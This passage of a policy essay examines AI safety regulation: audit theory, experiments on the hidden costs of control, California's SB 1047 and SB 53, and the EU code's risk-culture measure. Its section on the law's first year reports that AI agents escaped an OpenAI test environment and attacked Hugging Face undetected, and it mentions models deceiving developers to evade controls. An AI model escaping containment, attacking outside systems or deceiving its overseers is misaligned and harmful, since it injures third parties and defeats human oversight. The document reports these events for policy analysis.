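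In his *Piper 25* conference speech, published by Judiciary UK, Haddon-Cave traced the underlying causes to a failure of leadership, culture and priorities. That supports the weak version of the claim about culture. Yet many of his 84 recommendations were formal measures to clarify who was responsible and simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that the people writing them would look for dangers rather than argue them away.

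### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), suspects that the trouble has causes beyond careless individuals. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), his book on the subject, argues that political demands for accountability drove the growth of auditing, and that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. It is often unclear how an audit produces the assurance it offers, and audits can distort the work of the organisations being audited. According to LSE's summary of his research, organisations adopted numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable".

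This could happen in AI testing. An expert who probes a model for two weeks may reach a judgement that is hard to put on a form, whereas a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge produces a score. A company that expects an audit has a reason to prefer the multiple-choice test, even if it reveals less about danger. Staff can then run the test correctly on every model, and the auditor can accurately confirm that they did.

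Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when an organisation adopts the visible parts of a rule without the substance. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Many set up anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures, and she found that judges came to accept these as signs of fair treatment, often without looking closely at whether they worked. An AI regulator could similarly accept frameworks, safety officers and signed forms as signs of safety without looking closely at whether they work.

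A complete file proves little if anyone can assemble one, and an auditor can learn far more by trying to prove the file wrong than by seeing that it is complete. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and that all the careful companies and 90 of the careless ones have complete files. A complete file then raises an outsider's estimate that a company is careful from 50% to only 53% (100 out of 190), hardly more than the company's saying it cares about safety would. Now suppose an auditor repeats one test from each file, and the original result holds up for 95 of the careful companies and 30 of the careless ones. A company that passes this check has a 76% chance of being careful (95 out of 125).

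Power has become somewhat less pessimistic about auditing. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) concludes that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add it. The paper also responds to critics who, as Power (2024) recalls in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, had asked how auditing kept spreading. Power's answer is that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits, so that they go on to produce more auditable records.

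How much an audit proves depends partly on what happens when the auditor finds a fault. Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit nobody can fail does not serve its full purpose. If a company quietly corrects the problems its auditors find, the public never learns about them, and the audit amounts to product testing. They want auditors to report a misrepresentation even after the company has corrected it, because a company that lied about one thing may have lied about others.

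They also point out that audits work better where staff value safety. Nuclear and aviation firms take note of the faults that auditors find, because a safety failure is a business failure for them. People who see an audit as hostile or pointless may patch the faults as cheaply as they can, or deceive the auditor. A good culture therefore makes audits more useful, but they are still needed.

### When control puts people off

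A more awkward objection is that controls may make conscientious people less careful. The best-known evidence comes from a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006). One player, the agent, received 120 points and could pass any number of them to a second player, the principal, who started with none. The principal received two points for each one the agent passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum transfer or leave the agent free to decide.

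When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents passed 23 on average if she left them free and 17.5 if she imposed it. With a minimum of 5, imposing it cut the average from about 25 to 12. Selfish agents would pass nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so a principal facing only selfish agents should always impose the minimum. A minimum of 20 reduced the average much less, because it made the selfish agents pass much more. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the principal's decision as a sign of distrust.

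This might also happen at an AI company. A team that would have spent a month trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities might learn that the law requires 40 hours of testing. The staff might then stop after 40 hours, either because they feel insulted or because they decide that 40 hours must be enough.

Later experiments confirm that this reaction exists, but their results differ on how much it matters. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to replicate *The Hidden Costs of Control*, by Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, and classes the outcome as mixed. They "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control", but the costs were usually too small to outweigh the benefits. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compared people who played such a game online with people who played it in a laboratory. Control worked significantly better online, and principals earned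 most when they chose the highest level of control.

Evidence from real work is also mixed. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for hidden costs of control. Workers did put in more effort when treated kindly, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did. *Monitoring Motivation and Management* describes a field experiment in which an employer varied how closely it monitored its staff. A significant fraction behaved roughly like rational cheaters, who shirk when they are less likely to get caught, but many others did not respond at all. Their reactions depended partly on how well they thought the employer treated them.

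In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties. Whatever the penalties, it also made the students substantially less punctual, which was not being monitored. An AI company under inspection might likewise get better at the tests inspectors check and worse at following up odd results that they don't check.

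The study with the most worrying implications for AI is probably Herz and Zihlmann's *Adverse Effects of Control?* (2024). They paid 693 online workers a dollar each to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, some easy to read and some hard. They then offered the workers a second batch, and told a randomly chosen group that anyone who marked more than eight of those pictures as unreadable would not get paid. The researchers deliberately made this rule easy to get around by typing in nonsense, because they wanted to isolate any bad effects of control from the good ones.

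Control lowered performance by 5.5% on average. Workers who had put the most time into the first batch did 8.7% worse, while the others did no worse. Performance fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures and did not change significantly on the easiest third. Control therefore did the most harm when the work was hard and the workers were motivated. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is also hard work that depends on motivated people, and a clumsy rule about it would be easy to satisfy on paper.

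The result is less alarming for regulators for two reasons. First, the control reduced the number of very poor performers as well as very good ones. An employer who wants the highest total output loses from that trade, but the public may gain if the worst AI developer is the one most likely to cause a disaster. Second, the experiments put a boss in charge of a worker, whereas a regulator controls a company. An employee who fears that her managers will cut testing short may welcome a law that stops them and not feel insulted by it.

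### O'Neill on accountability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a broader version of the complaint in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002). She argued that targets and record-keeping in British public services were pulling professionals away from their real work. The procedures for preparing police cases were so demanding that the police could prepare fewer of them, and fewer criminals came to court. Doctors had less time to listen to patients. Officials chose performance indicators that were easy to measure, which gave schools a reason to pick an exam board with easier papers even if the syllabus was worse.

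On this view, accountability can damage trustworthiness as well as the public's trust. The teacher who picks the easier syllabus is responding sensibly to the rules, but it makes her a slightly worse teacher. O'Neill also doubts that openness makes people honest, because people who know the public will read everything they write "may massage the truth". An AI company that has to publish its test reports could write them so that they contain nothing of interest.

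O'Neill adds that the public seemed to trust professionals less as accountability grew. This is the least convincing part of her case, because much else changed in those years. She also doubts that polls measure trust, since people who tell a pollster they distrust an institution often still rely on it. The polls do at least suggest that more accountability had not revived trust as its supporters hoped.

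O'Neill calls for "intelligent accountability" rather than reliance on good intentions. Institutions would keep some freedom to run themselves but would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge them. In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says an audit is worth having only if it helps people tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy. She also sees little appetite for abolishing financial audit rather than reforming it.

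An AI company would then fill in fewer forms and answer more questions from someone who understands the tests. That person might ask the May testers why they stopped after two days, and judge whether their answer makes sense. People who can do this are scarce and cost more than a checklist. Their judgements are also harder to defend to a rival's lawyers than a finding that a signature is missing, so a regulator would still want them to write down their reasons and cite evidence that others can examine.

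### Evidence that can turn out to be false

A signed form is better evidence than a sincere remark over lunch, though not necessarily more truthful, because someone can later check it against a computer log, a witness's account or a second test, and the signer knows this. If nobody ever checks the forms, most of that advantage disappears, and companies can fill them in much as BAE Systems and its client filled in the Nimrod safety case.

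A current AI model can draft a long, plausible safety case in minutes, so a document's length and polish are now weak evidence of how hard anyone worked on it. The most useful records are those the writer does not fully control, such as automatic logs, a threshold the company lodged with an outside body before testing began, and results that another team can try to reproduce. The EU code already calls for companies to document much of their risk assessment, and proposals for auditing AI companies would give outsiders access to more.

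The wording of a record also matters. An inspector would know where to look for evidence against "The head of safety read the results of the second trial on 27 June." Hardly anything could disprove "Management gave due consideration to safety," so it is weak evidence even when signed.

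## How did responsible scaling fare as an argument in California?

In 2024 California's legislators debated whether the state should decide what AI companies must write down, and how precisely, or leave this to the companies, several of which had already published safety frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wanted to make the frameworks compulsory and let the state act against inadequate ones. Anthropic, drawing on its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied that companies should choose what their frameworks contained and the state should make sure they told the truth about them. Wiener's bill failed. The law California passed a year later follows much of Anthropic's argument but omits the part Anthropic had considered most important.

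### What SB 1047 required

Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 applied to AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set duties for each stage of a model's life.

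Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, even if its protocol allowed it.

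The bill also gave outsiders several ways to check on developers. From 2026, an independent auditor would examine each developer every year, including its internal controls. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an annual statement of compliance and describe the materials they had reviewed. The company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's attorney general. Employees, and contractors who worked on these risks, could take concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even about a dangerous model that broke no law.

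The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. For a first violation, the fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. But these fines applied only if the violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company neglected its tests and nothing went wrong, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply but could not collect the fine.

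To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A company could write its own protocol, but a weak one would look worse as competitors improved theirs.

### Anthropic's case for iteration

The bill had been tougher a month earlier. On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill and would support it only if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred. Under the July text, the state could seek large penalties from a company whose testing did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier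 Model Division, would write guidance that companies had to consider.

Anthropic argued from its experience applying its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches, where it had found the policy effective and not too burdensome. But although Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. If the people who wrote a policy could not foresee how it would work, officials who had never built an AI model would probably do worse. Anthropic called such frameworks "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. It wanted companies to try different plans until the best ones became clear.

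This is fairly persuasive evidence that good rules are hard to write, partly because Anthropic had to admit flaws in its own policy to provide it. It is weaker evidence for letting companies interpret their plans alone. A company that finds an ambiguity a week before a launch has a financial reason to choose the more convenient reading, and an outsider might choose differently.

Under Anthropic's alternative, developers of models that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish a plan, didn't follow it, or lied about it, but it could also step in if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its poor plan had contributed, even if someone else had misused the model.

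Anthropic called liability the core of the proposal. It pointed out that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But it argued that AI developers can train their models to refuse such requests, and therefore have a duty to look into how people might misuse the models.

Anthropic never asked California to trust its staff. It said it cared deeply about beneficial technology, but it also wrote that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively" and that regulation should supply them. It argued for discretion on the grounds that developers knew the technology better than officials did and that the science was young. Neither reason depended on what developers' staff believed. Anthropic even recommended its approach to honest sceptics, who could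 decline, "at their own peril", to guard against risks they did not believe in.

That recommendation shows a weakness in relying on liability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company $10 billion in damages, the true chance of one is 1 in 1,000, and a $1 million testing programme would prevent it. The expected loss is $10 million, so the programme is well worth paying for. But if the company's leaders think the chance is one in a million, they expect to lose only $10,000 and do not pay for the programme. The threat of liability therefore works best on companies that already take the danger seriously, while an inspector can insist on the tests whatever the leaders believe.

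Some of Anthropic's smaller requests would also have made lies harder to catch. It wanted to give companies 15 days to report an incident, drop the references to perjury, require less precision and reproducibility in testing procedures, and exclude contractors from the whistleblower protections. It gave practical reasons, for instance that a 72-hour deadline would distract people from responding to the incident, and it wanted to keep protection for employees who reported false statements. But if a state can enforce little besides honesty before a disaster, it needs good ways to detect lies.

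### OpenAI and the employees

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle the national security risks of AI. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. He said the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt a developer, and that it required large developers only to carry out safety tests they had already promised.

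Wiener was right that the companies had made such promises. OpenAI had its own framework, and in May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. But "only" understated what the bill added. A company can later abandon a voluntary promise, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to satisfy an auditor and perhaps a judge. OpenAI's opposition is some evidence that it valued the freedom to change course, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI planned to do so, because a company that fully meant to keep its promises could still object that the auditors might be incompetent.

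Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered Kwon publicly. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make powerful AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop it safely, honestly and responsibly. They also contrasted the opposition to SB 1047 with their former boss Sam Altman's repeated calls for regulation.

On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged the governor to sign the bill. They considered it feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to take reasonable precautions. The signatories were few compared with the companies' total staff. But many of the most worried workers asked for binding rules, which is a problem for anyone who argues that AI workers' worry justifies lighter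 ones.

### What Anthropic won

By then legislators had made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, although a nine-member board and an existing state agency took over part of its role. They limited the large fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. They also made the quality of a company's plan relevant to liability, and removed the references to perjury and an unrelated rule about uniform pricing.

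Legislators refused other requests. Incident reports remained due within 72 hours, contractors kept whistleblower protection, and companies that rent out computing power still had to check the identity of large customers. The attorney general could still seek a court order over any part of the bill before harm occurred. An earlier California State Assembly analysis had described amendments that would start outside audits in 2028, but the final bill started them in 2026.

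Anthropic sent a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. One worry was that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", which might let the state dictate precautions after all.

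Anthropic also conceded in the letter that although many AI companies had detailed safety plans, the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans" or the results of tests. Critics of self-regulation could have made the same point. Anthropic added that openness alone would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability, insurance, or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

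Anthropic also estimated how long its argument would apply. It wrote that detailed rules work in mature industries such as aerospace and cars, and might suit AI in "as little as 2-3 years". The two-year mark was August 2026. A company that asks for discretion because a science is young should expect to lose some of that discretion as the science matures, whereas an appeal to the good character of staff has no such time limit.

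### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mainly objects to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He said any approach should rest on empirical evidence and keep pace with the technology.

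Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not say that AI companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, and his first objection even points towards covering more developers. His message comes closest to Anthropic's argument where he wrote that "adaptability is critical" with such a young technology, but he did not credit the companies' frameworks or their staff's concern.

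The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards the governor objected to mostly required developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom's objection to the threshold also looks weaker because a year later he signed a law that used the same one, 10^26 operations. He may have changed his mind, or the threshold may have mattered less to him than the burdens attached to it.

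Industry pressure may also have played a part. The Los Angeles Times mentioned Silicon Valley's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Even if he wanted to keep the industry happy, that would not show that he trusted it.

### "Trust, but verify"

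Newsom asked a group of experts to work out what California should do instead. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. According to Senator Scott Wiener's press release *What They Are Saying*, the report endorsed no particular bill but promoted a "trust, but verify" approach. It also found that, since the group's March draft, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons.

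The report drew lessons from the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose researchers understood the harm their products did while the companies publicly cast doubt on it. The public suffered because nobody made the companies share what they knew. More sincere concern among the scientists would have changed little unless they could also make their findings public.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the slogan's "trust" a narrower meaning than faith in companies' good intentions. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting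 too long may leave the public exposed.

That is close to Anthropic's reasoning in 2024. Cuéllar, who helped write both reports, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses both moves and says the two men finished their work on it beforehand. Few people understand both AI and regulation, so some such moves are hard to avoid, but they are a good reason to judge the approach by what the law lets outsiders check.

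### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the experts' approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California promised to "build public trust" while encouraging innovation.

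The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

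Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of using a model inside the company. When it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

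The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely believed a misleading statement therefore still has to show that its belief was reasonable, and it will need evidence such as test results to do so.

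Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the attorney general without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports, update them monthly on the investigation, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

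The two texts differ most in what they let the state demand:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the safety plan | Enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it | A description of the company's approach to ten topics |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Only if the company's own framework contains one |
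| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes, if they work on critical risks | No |
| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |

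Legislators removed some of SB 53's stronger provisions late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans, but the bill it described still included outside audits from 2030, which the enacted law does not. A September Assembly analysis lists further cuts. Legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

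*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late changes narrowed the group of people the law protects. It does not protect an engineer who works on a product and learns by chance that a safety test was faked. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53, but not necessarily if she reports a danger that breaks no rule.

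### Discretion in exchange for honesty

SB 53 gave companies most of the discretion that Anthropic had asked for. In return, the law required them to follow their published plans and tell the truth about them. The invented company, for example, planned a release on 30 June after novices scored 53%, above its 50% threshold for extra safeguards. Under SB 53, it could raise the threshold to 55% on 27 May and release the model without them. But it would have to publish the new threshold and its reasons within 30 days, by 26 June, four days before the release.

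If the company instead kept the 50% threshold but quietly ignored it, or falsely announced that an outside team had tested the safeguards, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. Before SB 53, no California law specifically required an AI company to follow its own safety framework, so its promise to do so was close to empty. The penalty gives outsiders more reason to rely on that promise.

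When Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, explained how it would comply, it wrote that the law ensures companies cannot "quietly" drop their safety commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. That description is accurate, but the law still allows companies to drop their commitments openly.

Anthropic also chose to keep two documents. It offers its new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, remains voluntary and may go further. This makes sense for a company that wants to set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. But it means the attorney general probably cannot fine Anthropic merely for departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy, unless the compliance framework contains the same commitment. He could still act if Anthropic made a materially misleading statement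 about what it had done.

Because a company is liable for breaking its own plan, it also has a reason to write a vague one, with promises such as "We use outside testing where appropriate". SB 1047 would have prohibited this by requiring plans specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had complied. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. This may be its most damaging omission, because requiring a company to be honest about its plan achieves little if the plan commits it to almost nothing.

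The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the main duties apply. If delaying a launch by a month would cost a company $50 million, the fine would not persuade it to wait, even if the company were certain to be fined. Several violations could add up, though, and a public lawsuit might hurt more than the fine. The state can also impose these fines before anyone gets hurt, whereas the large fines in SB 1047 as passed required harm or an imminent threat.

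SB 53 also lacks the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. According to Wiener's press release, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and a court might well treat a company's framework as evidence of what the company considered reasonable. But Anthropic had warned in its letter to Newsom that companies could publish weak plans and face little more than disapproval, and by that standard SB 53 is only a partial solution.

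It is hard to say how much Anthropic contributed to this outcome, because the experts' report, the governor's wishes and lobbying by companies that opposed any law also pushed in a similar direction. The argument about a young science did well in California, and other states have since accepted versions of it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of California's main texts, from the letters to the statute, justifies the companies' discretion by claiming that their staff are sincere.

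### The first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it was complying with the law. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The watchdog could make its case because OpenAI had to publish the framework, but OpenAI had also chosen the wording that let it dispute the allegation.

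A much more serious case followed in July, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake. The law's definitions help explain the gap. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

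SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's computers would probably have met that test. In September 2025, legislators limited some of SB 53's reportable incidents to those that caused harm, which removed much of the law's value as an early warning less than a year before the state needed one.

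In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Legislators could judge the proposed amendments on their merits, whether or not the request was sincere.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack that month. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The California Department of Justice announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections, so he had to rely on the general powers of his office, and he used them only after the attack had caused harm.

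Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition law lets prosecutors rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter to the case.

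The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta's lawyers say that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. They also blame OpenAI's internal culture. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but it can compare the company's assurances with its computer logs, its alerts and the messages its staff sent in July. California's unfair competition law does not require proof that a company meant to deceive, so OpenAI could lose even if everyone who gave those assurances believed them.

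## How did the EU code of practice treat risk culture?

SB 53 has no rule about a company's culture, so Bonta's lawyers could criticise OpenAI's culture only as part of a case about misleading and endangering the public. By contrast, companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", as well as to test their models, report serious incidents and put named people in charge of risk.

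The promise about culture adds to the code's other promises without replacing any of them. Even a company that could prove it had the best culture in the industry would still have to run the same tests and send the same reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI. The code therefore follows the weak version of the claim about culture, with one small exception for companies that the AI Office believes are acting in good faith.

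### What signing the code means

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, has since August 2025 required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic risks" (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It leaves most decisions about how to meet these duties to others, and its list of duties does not mention culture.

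Independent experts wrote the code to set out a method for complying with the Act, and finished it in July 2025. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe it as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but add that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could therefore keep every promise in the code and still lose a case under the Act. Companies that refuse to sign can demonstrate compliance in another way, but in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes would give them.

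The AI Office can therefore do little about a bad culture that hasn't led to a breach of the Act. The Commission can't fine a company merely because its staff are afraid to speak up. Officials would have to show, for example, that the company failed to assess a serious risk because of that fear. The Act does require the Commission to consider a company's promises under the code when it sets a fine, so the promise about culture could affect the fine.

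The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the promise about culture has no practical effect yet for many of the 21.

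Signing the code is weak evidence about a company's culture, because signing reduces paperwork, which appeals to companies whether or not their staff worry about AI. Meta's refusal to sign is also weak evidence, since a careful company could have the same legal objections, and Meta still has to obey the AI Act.

### Seven signs of a healthy culture

The code's rule on culture is Measure 8.3. It requires a company to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for managing risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like.

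| Example in the code | What a company could show an inspector | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Emails, slides and recordings of meetings | Whether leaders follow the framework when it costs them something |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Written objections and the replies to them | How many objections people kept to themselves |
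| Incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks | Bonus terms and reporting lines | Whether promotions quietly reward the opposite |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the results | Whether staff would act as they answered |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports | A log with dates and outcomes | Whether the company's response was good enough |
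| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The notice and its date | Whether anyone read it or believed it |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Very little until someone speaks up | Why a person who spoke up later lost her job |

The annual notice is the easiest of these to check and probably the least informative. Even a company that punishes its critics could spend a few minutes each year emailing its whistleblower policy to all staff, and keep the email as proof.

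Surveys and reporting logs are more useful because their results can count against the company. For example, a survey might find that only 40% of staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. But the company still chooses the questions and the date of the survey, and experts disagree about how well surveys measure culture.

Suppose one company logs 60 reports in a year and another of the same size logs two. The first may have more problems, or its staff may be more willing to report them, and an inspector could not tell which from the totals alone. The inspector would learn more by choosing ten reports at random and finding out who read each one, how long the reply took and what changed.

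Evidence of the tone that leaders set is harder to produce. The code's example is that leaders clearly communicate the framework to staff, which a chief executive can do in an hour. Accepting a month's delay because the framework called for more tests would be better evidence, but a company might face such a choice only once or twice a year. Openness to challenge leaves a record when someone objects, as the invented tester did on 14 May when she objected that her team had worked for only two days. A file with no objections may mean that nobody disagreed, or that those who did were afraid to say so.

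Non-retaliation is the strangest of the seven, because a company can meet this test by frightening all its staff into silence, which leaves it no one to retaliate against. When someone does speak up, the wording is broad, covering dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace, provided that the person had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It is less clear whether the wording covers people who go to the public. The text mentions "publishing" information, but the words "to competent authorities" later in the same sentence may limit it to people who inform officials.

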